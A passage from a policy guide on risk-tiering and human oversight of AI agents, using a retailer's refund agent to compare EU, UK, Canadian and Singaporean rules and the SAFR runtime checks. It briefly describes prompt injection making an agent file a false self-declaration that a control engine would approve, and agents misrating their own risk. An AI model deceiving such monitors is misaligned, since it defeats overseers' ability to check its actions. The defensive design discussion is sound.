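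The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The European Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus left the four conditions and the profiling exception unchanged. However, it would have removed one of the two duties in Article 6(4), which requires a provider that claims the exemption to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The proposal kept the documentation duty but dropped registration, so a provider that relies on the exemption should check whether the amended text still requires registration.

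The Act also deals with one form of scope creep. Under Article 25, an organisation that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the duties of a provider. Suppose the retailer's finance team notices that the refund agent has data on which customers pay reliably, and lets it decide who may pay in instalments. The agent then assesses creditworthiness, so the retailer, which had bought a customer-service tool, has the legal duties of a company that builds credit-scoring systems. The same could happen if a manager had the agent rate the refund reviewers from its logs, because evaluating workers' performance is also on the list of high-risk uses.

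### When advice counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts individual decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal effect on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. For decisions under a contract or by consent, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome.

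In the SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21, December 2023), the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process and calling the model advisory. Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan after receiving such a score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain it. SCHUFA described its method only in broad terms and argued that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

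The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges reasoned that, under a narrower reading, the lender could say its staff had decided, and the agency could say it had only supplied a number. The applicant could not then get an explanation from the lender, which did not know how the agency had produced the score.

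The judgment makes the tier depend on how people use the output. Suppose the retailer buys a fraud score from a supplier, and its reviewers refuse nearly every refund request that scores above 80. If the refusals affect customers significantly enough, the supplier may legally be making automated decisions, even though it doesn't refuse the refunds itself. If the reviewers investigate high scores and often pay anyway, the supplier probably isn't making automated decisions, even if its contract and product description are the same.

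SCHUFA concerned two separate companies, but when the retailer's own reviewers approve its own agent's proposals, the main issue is whether their involvement is real. Guidance from European data protection authorities requires more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. A high approval rate does not show whether the involvement is real, but a retailer that cannot show what its reviewers examined has little evidence that it is.

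The same question arises for any system described as decision support. IMDA reports that Bank of Singapore uses agents to draft memos on the sources of its clients' wealth, but gives them no authority to decide anything. Designated staff review the drafts and give final approval. A lawyer applying the reasoning in SCHUFA to such a system would want to know how often those staff depart from the draft.

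The United Kingdom still regulates significant decisions that are solely automated, but less strictly. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and when judging this the organisation must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Organisations may generally make significant automated decisions without meeting one of the old exceptions, but they must inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. These limits could apply even to refunds, because a customer returning a glucose monitor may describe their illness in the request.

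UK courts do not have to follow SCHUFA because it was decided after Brexit. But the duty to consider profiling supports a similar conclusion, since a reviewer who has little more than a score will find it hard to show meaningful involvement.

### Canada's directive: tiers by score

The Canadian Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments when they make administrative decisions about people or businesses. It covers systems that assist a human decision-maker as well as those that replace one, so a department cannot avoid the directive by calling a system advisory.

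Before using a system, the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system, the decision, the data and the people affected, and publishes the results. The answers produce a score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum, and the score determines one of four levels:

| Level | Score | Expected effect | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system may decide |
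| II | 26–50% | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | The system may decide |
| III | 51–75% | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person must decide |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A person must decide |

Higher levels also require more outside review, more detailed explanations and approval by a more senior official. Level III systems need approval from the department's deputy head, and Level IV systems need approval from the Treasury Board. Unlike the AI Act, the directive bases the tier mainly on how severe and long-lasting the effect on people is, and it specifies the level at which a person must make the final decision.

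The scoring has a weakness at the boundary between Levels II and III. The questionnaire awards points for mitigation, such as consulting experts, checking data for bias and protecting privacy. A department that earns at least 80% of these points may reduce its risk score by 15%. A system with a raw score of 55% then falls from Level III to Level II, and a person no longer has to make the final decision. The reduction is reasonable if the measures prevent errors, but they do not make a wrong decision easier to reverse, and reversibility is part of what separates the two levels.

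The department must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. This is the directive's most useful rule for dealing with scope creep. If a department approved a system to sort applications by completeness and then lets it recommend refusals, the old level no longer applies, even if the software is unchanged.

### Singapore's guidance for AI agents

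Singapore has guidance specifically for AI agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the minister for digital development launched IMDA's framework on 22 January 2026. IMDA published version 1.5, with feedback from more than 60 companies, on 20 May and updated it on 5 June. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes the framework as a best-practice guide, so companies can depart from it without breaking a law.

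IMDA treats risk as a combination of impact and likelihood. Impact depends on how much error the task tolerates, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or external systems, whether it can change data or only read it, how many kinds of action it can take, and whether its actions can be reversed. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy and exposure to outside content, the complexity of the task and of the whole system, and whether an outside company supplies or runs the agent. Access to external systems counts towards both, because an agent with such access can leak data and receive malicious instructions.

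There are no points or official tiers. Instead, IMDA suggests where a person should have to approve an action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making final decisions in medicine or law;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- actions above a limit that the user has set, such as purchases over a certain sum.

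Companies have to turn these factors into tiers themselves. In one of IMDA's case studies, the software company Dayos scored every type of internal IT request on how severe a mistake would be, how easily it could be reversed, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, including password resets and access requests, fell into the lowest tier. For these, the agent works with the employee who made the request, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For the next 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer must approve it. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to security and permissions.

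The example is practical, but its tiers depend heavily on how a ticket is labelled. An access request belongs to the lowest tier and a permission change to the highest, although granting access usually means changing a permission. The agent also reads the ticket and judges its urgency and complexity, so a wrong label could lead to the wrong level of control. Dayos argues that mistakes in the lowest tier do no lasting damage because every action there is reversible. An engineer can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but someone may already have used it to read a file.

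Dayos reports that replacing its old ticketing system saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. Error rates from the fortnightly audits would be more useful for judging the tiers, but the case study doesn't include them.

MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, bases its tiers more directly on autonomy. It places agents on five levels according to factors such as their permissions, data and human oversight. Lower-level agents go through a light approval process, mid-level agents need an impact assessment, and higher-level agents need a technical review and, where appropriate, testing. MSD is also installing software that enforces policy while agents run, and will not enable the higher levels of autonomy until this is in place. Dayos instead uses the type of ticket to determine what an agent may do.

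### Singapore's guidelines for financial institutions

Banks and insurers in Singapore face firmer expectations. On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued its Guidelines on AI Risk Management. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

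An institution must first know which AI systems it uses. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026), its inventory of them should record each system's approved uses, its training data and the people accountable for it. If the inventory records only a product's name, reviewers cannot detect scope creep, because they have no approved use to compare with the actual one.

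The institution then assesses each use. The 2025 draft required this assessment to cover impact, complexity and reliance, according to MAS's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). Mondaq's *Managing Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises earlier MAS recommendations to banks, explains that reliance takes into account the autonomy given to the AI and the involvement of people. The Straits Times describes similar factors in the final guidelines, including the consequences of poor performance and the extent of autonomy.

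Basic policies are enough for uses where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm, such as drafting emails or summarising internal meetings. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting need closer scrutiny and stronger controls. Institutions have to judge the uses in between for themselves, and two banks could reasonably rate the same agent differently.

The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports two deadlines. Institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4, which cover oversight, the inventory and risk assessment, from 7 October 2027. They have until 7 October 2028 to meet Sections 5 and 6, which cover controls such as testing, monitoring and human oversight, as well as staff and technical capacity. A bank may therefore have to classify an agent as high-risk a year before MAS expects the matching controls to be in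 place.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed safeguards for AI agents in July 2026 and plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for them, according to CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026).

### Where the refund agent falls

Some of these schemes would not bind the retailer, but applying them all to the same agent shows how much its risk tier depends on the criterion used. The table covers requests of up to $200, which the agent decides alone when its confidence is high enough.

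| Scheme | Who must follow it | Class of the agent or decision | Is a person needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and users of AI in the EU | Not high-risk, because refunds are not in Annex III | No, but customers should know they are dealing with AI |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations handling data under EU law | Restricted if a refusal has a legal or similarly significant effect | If restricted, at the customer's request |
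| UK Articles 22A–22D | Organisations handling data under UK law | Significant or not, on a similar test | If significant, at the customer's request |
| Canada's directive | Federal departments | Probably Level I or II | Not for the final decision |
| IMDA | Nobody; voluntary | No fixed tiers, but payments appear among irreversible actions | Suggested before payment |
| MAS Guidelines | Financial institutions in Singapore | The institution's own rating | Depends on the rating |

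It is unclear whether Article 22 of the GDPR restricts automated refund refusals, because most are an annoyance and much less serious than losing a loan or a job. But a customer may have a legal right to the money, and $200 matters more to some people than to others. The case for restriction is stronger when a fraud flag closes someone's account. The AI Act's entry on creditworthiness exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so such a flag may be outside the high-risk class and still be restricted under Article 22.

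IMDA treats payments differently in two passages. Its list of actions that may need approval includes making payments, with no minimum amount. Elsewhere it describes an arrangement in which the agent needs approval only for critical steps, such as payments above a preset amount. The retailer's agent works this way. Both passages are examples, so the retailer could cite either.

The larger difference between IMDA's example and Article 22 is which of the agent's mistakes they guard against. IMDA's example would have a person approve payments, where a mistake costs the retailer money, while Article 22 would mainly protect people against refusals. A retailer that followed only IMDA's list could have staff approve every payment while the agent still refused customers by itself. The retailer should therefore list paying and refusing as separate actions, each with its own tier.

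Human review can also make risk tiering circular. Suppose a retailer rates an agent as high-risk because it works alone, then adds a reviewer and lowers the rating to medium. If medium-risk agents need no reviewer, the retailer could remove the reviewer, which would make the agent high-risk again. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* reports that the MAS draft would have institutions assess both *inherent* risk, before controls, and *residual* risk, after them. Institutions can then use the inherent rating to choose an agent's controls and the residual rating to check whether those controls are enough, so a lower rating that depends on a reviewer would not justify removing the reviewer.

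### Can a fixed tier follow a changing agent?

Critics object that a tier describes an agent only as it was when someone classified it. Suppose the retailer lets its refund agent email customers, then connects it to a courier's system, then gives it a browser. IMDA points out that an agent with a computer and browser can do anything a person could do with them. Yet under the AI Act the agent would stay in the same class throughout, because its purpose would still be refunds.

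Annex III of the Act sorts systems by what they are for, so an agent that screens job applicants is as high-risk as any other system that does so. Liu and colleagues argue that the Act fails to consider agents because legislators wrote it before agents were common. This is too strong as a general claim, but it is fair for agents with a broad purpose, whose danger comes from their tools and permissions.

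Defenders of tiers can reply that an organisation can assign them to actions rather than whole agents, so that each new tool has its own controls. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, works roughly this way in IMDA's account. By default it can read files without approval. It needs approval to edit them, and that approval expires at the end of the session. Approval to run a command can be permanent for a project, but the system can require approval again if a later command looks suspicious, even if the user has approved similar ones.

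Tiers for single actions still miss harm that builds up over many of them. With the payroll agent from Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the combined bank transfer before each monthly run, and secure hardware blocks anything outside the approved limits. The retailer could likewise set a monthly ceiling on total automatic refunds, which would limit the damage if a faulty update made the agent pay thousands of small claims it should have refused.

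Organisations can also reassess a use's risk tier when something changes. IMDA suggests four groups of triggers: technical changes such as a new model or tool, changes in the business or its environment, signs of worse performance, and new legal requirements. Liu and colleagues call for a new assessment whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or setting change.

Their framework, ARC, is a useful test of this reply because it scores tools and permissions directly. Suppose an agent scores 2 for system reach because it uses several internal systems, and no higher on anything else. If the retailer connects it to the courier's system, its reach score rises to 3 and the whole agent moves from medium to high risk. The agent's tier under the AI Act would not change, whereas ARC raises it without anyone having to decide how important the courier is.

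But this works only once, because a second or third score of 3 doesn't change the tier. The refund agent already starts in the top tier, so the retailer could add a browser, long-term memory and the power to direct other agents, and reassessment would leave it in the same tier each time. The retailer should therefore keep the twelve separate scores and treat an increase in any of them as a reason for review, even if the tier stays the same.

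The rule also pushes most agents into higher tiers. If an agent had a 90% chance of scoring 1 on each of the twelve dimensions, independently of the others, it would have only about a 28% chance of being rated low-risk. Liu and colleagues apply the framework to seven typical kinds of agent and rate four as high-risk, three as medium-risk and none as low-risk. Even a tool that only completes lines of code is medium-risk, because it remembers the session and sees internal code. The strictness is deliberate, but a company that puts nearly everything in the upper tiers still has to decide where its reviewers should spend their time.

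The worked examples also show how much the scoring leaves to judgement. Liu and colleagues give a typical transaction agent, which can execute purchases and payments, a 1 for action authority. Their rubric assigns that score to systems that only read or advise, and a 3 to those with full authority over transactions. The agent totals 15 points and is medium-risk, but a 3 would raise its total to 17 and make it high-risk. They also score its actions as fully reversible, whereas IMDA names payments as an example of irreversible ones. Their examples therefore place this agent in a lower tier than an advisory system that handles regulated data and leaves the decision to a person, which they rate high-risk.

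The rubric's designers scored payments as advice in these examples, which are illustrations rather than assessments of real systems. A careful user might correct the scores, but a busy project team could make the same mistake, especially when a lower score means less paperwork. Two people should score each agent independently, and a third should settle any difference that affects the controls.

Triggers work only if somebody notices them. The retailer will know when it adds a tool, because an engineer has to connect it. It may not know that customers have begun to describe warranty claims as refunds, or that the agent now decides 8,500 requests a month on its own instead of 7,000. No single event marks when either change becomes important. Canada's directive handles this better than a list of triggers alone, because it also requires departments to review their assessments on a schedule. The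 retailer's review date of 15 January 2027 has the same purpose, provided that someone compares what the agent has been doing with what the policy allows.

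## Who may stop, overrule or appeal a model's decision

A risk tier determines which refund requests a person should see, but not what that person may do about a bad proposal, who may switch the agent off, or how a customer can get a wrong refusal changed. Policies often call all of this "human oversight", but it requires at least five separate powers, and different people need to hold them.

### Five powers and who holds them

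The table shows how the retailer might assign them. The time limits are illustrative, except those for staff concerns, which come from an EU directive.

| Power | Holder | Trigger | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over a case | The agent and the software around it | A low score, a sum above $200, an allegation of fraud | A reviewer answers within one working day | The case goes to a deputy, then a supervisor; the agent neither pays nor refuses |
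| Overrule a decision | A reviewer for proposals; a supervisor for decisions already carried out | Disagreement with the agent | Before approval, or within 90 days of the decision | The proposal has no effect |
| Suspend the agent | Any reviewer or supervisor on shift | Repeated errors or an unexplained change in behaviour | Immediate; the owner responds within one working day | The agent stays off and people do its work |
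| Raise a concern past a manager | Any employee | The manager ignores or causes the problem | Acknowledgement in seven days, a response within three months after that | The concern goes to the board's audit committee |
| Contest an outcome | The customer | A refusal or a partial refund | 60 days to appeal, ten working days to answer | Appeals up to $200 succeed; larger ones go to a senior manager |

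None of these powers can replace the others. If the agent gives a wrong refusal a confidence score of 0.98, it won't hand the case to a person. A reviewer who overrules a proposal corrects one case, but the agent may repeat the mistake in the next. Suspending the agent stops the repetition but doesn't reverse its earlier refusals. The affected customers can appeal, and they often know about errors that no employee has seen.

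Employees need a way to bypass their manager because the person who can fix a problem may have a reason not to. For example, only the head of customer service may restart the refund agent. If her bonus depends on how fast her team clears requests, a reviewer who reports to her will find it hard to argue that the agent should stay off.

### What the law provides

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system in a safe state. These requirements apply to the product, so a bank could buy a credit-scoring system with a stop button and still forbid its staff to use it.

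Article 26 therefore requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the organisation has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the supervisory authority without undue delay. Neither article sets a deadline in hours or covers what happens to a case when the overseer is away. The Digital Omnibus postponed both articles, along with the other high-risk duties.

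Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives affected people a right to an explanation. It applies to most of the uses in Annex III, if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain what part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision, but it does not have to change the decision. If a bank employee properly considers a credit score and refuses a loan, the applicant may have a right to an explanation but no right to contest the refusal under Article 22 of the GDPR, because a person made the decision. Where Article 22 applies, the organisation normally has one month to respond to a request.

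Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. Organisations with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel and keep to the time limits in the table. Employees may also report directly to a public authority, and the directive prohibits retaliation. The refund agent isn't high-risk under the Act, but the directive also covers EU consumer law, so it may protect an employee who reports that the agent refuses refunds the law requires.

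California has gone further on discipline and dismissal. On 30 September 2026 its governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), that bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments.

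National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example of how the review could work. An AI tool reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer opens the employee's file and finds that the employee is on protected leave, so the employer has to drop the flag. However, the statute lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with either the data behind the output or other information, and a reviewer who checked only the timecards would find the same absences and confirm the flag. An employer that wants to catch such errors should require reviewers to check at least one source that the tool did not use.

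The statute also leaves "primarily relies" undefined, as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out. An employer might say that a manager made the decision and only glanced at the score. This defence is harder to make because, once someone shows in a legal proceeding that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

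The statute entitles a dismissed employee to a written notice, the name of a person to contact and, on request, a description of their own data that the system used. It doesn't give them a right to have anyone reconsider the dismissal. It requires a review only before the decision, by someone the employer chooses.

### How SAFR checks an action before it happens

These laws barely address the moment between an agent's choice and its effect. That moment is the focus of *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), the white paper that MAS published with industry in July 2026. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR is not regulatory guidance and neither sets nor anticipates supervisory expectations. Banks may adopt, adapt or ignore its design.

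Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes its four components: a check of the agent's identity, a store of controls, a "disposition engine" that chooses the outcome, and an audit log. Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, adds detail from the paper. An action goes through these steps:

1. **Authorisation.** The institution registers the agent and defines its mandate, meaning what it may do and on whose behalf. The institution also stores the controls that apply, which come from its own policies, regulation, product rules and customers' instructions.
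2. **Declaration.** Before acting, the agent submits a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The record includes the tools it called and the data it retrieved.
3. **Identification.** Software matches the agent to its entry in the register before it checks anything else.
4. **Checking.** The disposition engine compares the action with the controls. Some have a definite answer, such as a limit on a sum. Others require an estimate, such as whether the evidence is good enough.
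5. **Outcome.** The engine denies the action, escalates it to a person, executes it automatically, or lets it proceed under observation. The choice depends on reversibility, the money involved, the effect on the customer, regulatory sensitivity and how unusual the action is.
6. **Recording.** The log stores the envelope, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome, the reasons and the time each stage took. Nobody can alter earlier entries without leaving evidence.

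Under this design, the retailer's software would execute a $150 refund, escalate a $340 one and deny the agent's attempt to pay $2,500. It might let a $190 refund proceed under observation because the customer has already had three refunds that month. Observation doesn't prevent the payment, so it suits losses that the retailer can afford or recover.

The envelope is a weak point because the agent writes it. According to Boksic, the white paper acknowledges that a sophisticated prompt injection could make an agent submit a false record with no internal contradictions, which the engine would then approve. He recommends comparing the envelope with an independent record of the agent's requests. Boksic writes for Treblle, which sells software that keeps such records, but the advice is sound whoever supplies the software. The payment system could, for example, fetch the courier's record itself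 instead of trusting the agent's account.

Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install SAFR. The agent can produce the envelope itself before each action, or a gateway can intercept the requests of an existing agent. The advantage of a gateway is that it can catch requests the agent failed to declare. Companies including Mastercard, Visa and OCBC supplied use cases. MAS expects further pilots, according to its announcement, reproduced in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026).

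### Why loosening needs more authority than tightening

Some designs let anyone move a case to a stricter tier but let only a named authority move it to a more lenient one. The agent may never certify itself as lower risk. The difference in cost justifies this asymmetry. If a reviewer mistakenly moves a harmless refund to a stricter tier, the retailer spends $6 on a review and loses some time, whereas mistakenly moving a fraudulent $2,000 claim to a more lenient tier may lose it the full amount.

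An agent's assurance that its decision is low-risk is weak evidence, because the same misreading, such as a missed allegation of fraud, can affect both the decision and the agent's estimate of the risk.

In *Beyond Autonomy*, Pan and Hou (2026) build this rule into AgentRunner, software for companies that run chains of shops or restaurants. A "Worker" agent carries out each task in one of three tiers. In the Light tier, it acts without review by a second model. In the Standard tier, a second model, the "Critic", reviews the plan first. In the Full tier, a third model also checks the result, and a fourth tries to repair failures. In every tier, a gateway checks permissions and can hold a risky action until a person approves it.

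A Light task moves to a higher tier if, for example, the Worker chooses a tool that changes data or the task spreads to other branches. The Worker can't move it back down. The "Orchestrator" can once the risk is resolved, and an administrator can lower a tier by hand. But the Orchestrator is also an AI agent, so it may misread a case in the same way as the Worker. For cases with serious consequences, the retailer should name a person to decide whether to lower the tier.

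AgentRunner also has ways to weaken a control without lowering the tier. If the Critic objects with confidence below 0.6, it issues a warning instead of blocking the action. Trusted users can override the Critic with one click. Pan and Hou present these as remedies for false alarms, which make up 5–8% of the Critic's reviews. The first remedy is risky because it lets the task go ahead when the Critic's low confidence is a reason to ask a person.

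They tested AgentRunner on 537 real tasks collected over four weeks from their own platform:

| Setup | Tasks completed successfully | Risky operations without review | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent without these controls | 62.4% | 12.8% | $0.042 |
| Full tier for every task | 85.2% | 0.6% | $0.098 |
| Tiers without the Critic | 79.3% | 6.3% | $0.039 |
| AgentRunner | 88.9% | 0.5% | $0.041 |

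Removing the Critic raised the rate of unreviewed risky operations from 0.5% to 6.3%, which supports having a separate review before execution. The tests don't show that AgentRunner is safer than using the Full tier for everything, because the confidence interval for the 0.5% runs from 0.1% to 1.2%. No version let the Worker lower its own tier, so the experiment can't show how much forbidding this helps. All the tasks came from one platform whose software Pan and Hou were evaluating, and another company may get different results.

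Tightening by mistake did little harm. About 3% of Standard tasks were simple queries that had moved up unnecessarily, with a median delay of 4.2 seconds. But the extra reviewer was a model, and a person might take hours.

The printed rule for choosing the first tier also contains a mistake. It puts every task that changes data in Standard, however high its risk score, so a command to delete records across several brands would start there, although Pan and Hou's description assigns such tasks to Full. The deployed software presumably follows the description, because 14.9% of tasks ran in Full, but a company that copied the printed rule would give its most dangerous tasks too little scrutiny.

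### What an approval request has to show

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) points out that people who give an agent a goal also give it room to decide how to pursue that goal. A reviewer who is shown only "Approve refund of $340?" can't see those decisions, including which records the agent opened, which it ignored and whose statements it accepted.

Surapani and colleagues separate who authorised an action from where the information that prompted it came from. A reviewer needs to know both. If a request contains the sentence "a manager has agreed to this", it matters a great deal whether the sentence comes from the manager's note or the customer's email.

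A useful request for a refund decision would contain:

- the exact order, sum and receiving account, as the payment system will process them;
- the rule that sent the case to a person, because a large sum and contradictory evidence call for different checks;
- the original photograph and delivery record, with the source of each claim;
- the best evidence against the agent's proposal, and anything the agent could not establish;
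- the customer's other recent refunds, and whether the retailer can reverse this decision;
- the deadline, and what happens after it.

The approval should cover only the action shown on the screen. If the agent changes the amount from $340 to $390, or picks another account, it must ask again. AgentRunner's tools can help by previewing an action's effects without carrying it out.

Reviewers also need options besides approval. AgentRunner's Critic can approve a plan, ask for a revision, reject it, ask the user a question or escalate. For a human reviewer with a long queue and only an "approve" button, approval would be the easiest response, because any other would mean leaving the system.

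More information doesn't always help a reviewer. A $6 review pays for about 12 minutes of a reviewer who costs $30 an hour, so the reviewer will only skim a request with 20 attachments in no clear order. The evidence against the proposal should come first. A well-designed request makes a careful check possible, but experiments are needed to find out whether reviewers then catch the errors.

### When nobody answers

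According to Boksic, the SAFR paper criticises current escalation as often only a notification, an email or a flag on a dashboard, with no deadline or audit record. AgentRunner is stricter because it holds an action until a person confirms it, and saves the pending approval so that it survives a restart. Pan and Hou describe no time-out, so a request could wait indefinitely.

Waiting prevents an unauthorised payment, but it leaves a customer who wants $340 back without the money, just as a refusal would, and with no explanation or decision to appeal. The retailer therefore needs a deadline after which the case moves to a named deputy, who must already have permission to decide it.

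The default outcome of an unanswered appeal also determines who loses money when there are too few reviewers. If unanswered appeals fail, the retailer saves money by answering fewer of them. Granting unanswered appeals up to $200 makes the retailer bear the cost of its own delays. Doing the same for large sums would attract fraud, so unanswered appeals over large sums should go to someone more senior.

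Under California's law, an employer cannot dismiss someone based primarily on an automated system's output unless someone corroborates that output. With a veto, the action goes ahead unless someone stops it, so a veto suits only actions that would be acceptable without review.

### One refund, from doubt to appeal

On Monday at 9:00, a customer asks for a $340 refund because a coffee machine arrived with a cracked water tank, and she attaches a photograph. The agent finds the courier's record, which has her signature and no note of damage. Its assessment favours refusal, with a score of 0.71. The amount and the low score both require the agent to pass the case to a person, so it drafts a refusal and hands the case over.

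The reviewer is ill, and nobody has redirected his queue. The deadline passes at 9:00 on Tuesday, but the agent still can't pay or refuse. The software moves the case to the reviewer's deputy, records the delay and notifies the customer that she will have to wait another day.

The deputy has 40 extra cases that afternoon. The request begins "Customer signed for the parcel without reporting damage", which is true, and she approves the refusal. The email to the customer gives this reason, explains that an AI system proposed the decision and a person approved it, and includes a link for appeals.

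The customer appeals on Friday, writing that she signed for a sealed box and opened it the next morning. A supervisor who had no part in the refusal handles the appeal and reads the original records. The courier's form shows only that a parcel arrived. The supervisor reverses the decision, and the retailer pays the $340 on Wednesday, three working days after the appeal.

The supervisor then searches for other refusals that cite a signature and finds 38 from the past month. The agent made 31 of them alone, on orders of up to $200. She suspends the agent's power to refuse damage claims, sends those claims to reviewers and has people reconsider all 38. The owner may restore the power only after correcting the agent's instructions and testing the correction. If the owner restores it the same afternoon to shorten the queue, the supervisor can take the matter to internal audit.

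In this case the deadline and the appeal worked, but the approval did not. The deputy could have overruled the agent but had no good reason to, because the request presented a signature for a box as evidence of what was in it. Showing her the wording of the courier's form might have prevented the appeal.

### How widely to share these powers

Broad rights to escalate can overload reviewers. Suppose they can handle 1,500 cases a month and receive 1,350. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and handling times, the average time to a decision is 1/(capacity − arrivals), which is 1/150 of a month, or about five hours. If referrals rise by 10%, to 1,485, the average becomes 1/15 of a month, or two days. The extra referrals can delay everyone, including customers with urgent cases.

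Some reviewers refer cases to protect themselves, because they may be blamed for a wrong decision but rarely for passing a case up. The retailer can ask reviewers to state what they are unsure about, and can later tell them how the case ended so that they learn which cases they could have decided. Punishing unnecessary referrals would be a mistake, because reviewers would start to hide their doubts.

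Letting only a few people stop an agent can cost more than letting many do so. The agent decides 7,000 requests a month, or about ten an hour. Suppose a faulty update arrives on Friday evening, and only the owner, who is away until Monday morning, may stop the agent. In those 60 hours it makes about 600 decisions. If 20% are wrong and each mistake costs $60, the loss is $7,200. If a reviewer instead stops a working agent for two hours by mistake, people have to handle about 20 requests, at a total cost of $120. Letting reviewers stop the agent would therefore cover its cost if one stop in 60 prevented a $7,200 loss.

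If an organisation stops a system that sorts emergency calls and has nobody ready to take over, the stop itself may do harm. The right to stop such a system should still be broad, but the organisation has to staff and rehearse a fallback.

Appeals are harder to justify on the retailer's finances alone. Suppose 100 customers appeal against refusals in a month and 25 are right, with $60 at stake each. The retailer spends $600 on the reviews and pays out $1,500 to those 25 customers. It may keep some customers it would otherwise have lost, but most of the direct benefit goes to the people who get their money back. A retailer that considers only its own costs will tend to make appeals too difficult, which is a good reason for the law to guarantee them.

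## Rules for recording and approving changes

Before the refund agent may refuse damage claims again, its owner has to correct the instructions that let it treat a courier signature as proof that a parcel arrived undamaged. The correction is also a change that can cause new problems, which change control is meant to find before customers do. For example, an instruction to ignore courier signatures would end the wrong refusals, but it would also help customers who falsely claim that a parcel never arrived.

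### What belongs under change control

The outcome of a refund request depends on at least seven things, and six of them can change while the model stays the same. The retailer therefore needs to control more than the model, even though the model is the part it understands least.

| Item | Example of a change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.95 becomes 0.94 | The agent decides requests that a reviewer used to see |
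| Tier definition | "Alleges fraud" now means that the message contains the word "fraud" | A customer who writes "somebody else used my card" no longer reaches a person |
| Permitted tools | The agent can send email | It can promise a refund that it may not pay |
| Prompt | "Give the customer the benefit of the doubt" | It pays more doubtful claims, and its scores may no longer match its accuracy |
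| Model version | The supplier's newer version | It makes different mistakes |
| Reviewer staffing | Four reviewers do the work of five | Each case gets about 10 minutes instead of 12 |
| Audit rate | 60 cases a month instead of 300 | An audit without errors rules out error rates above 5%, where it used to rule out those above 1% |

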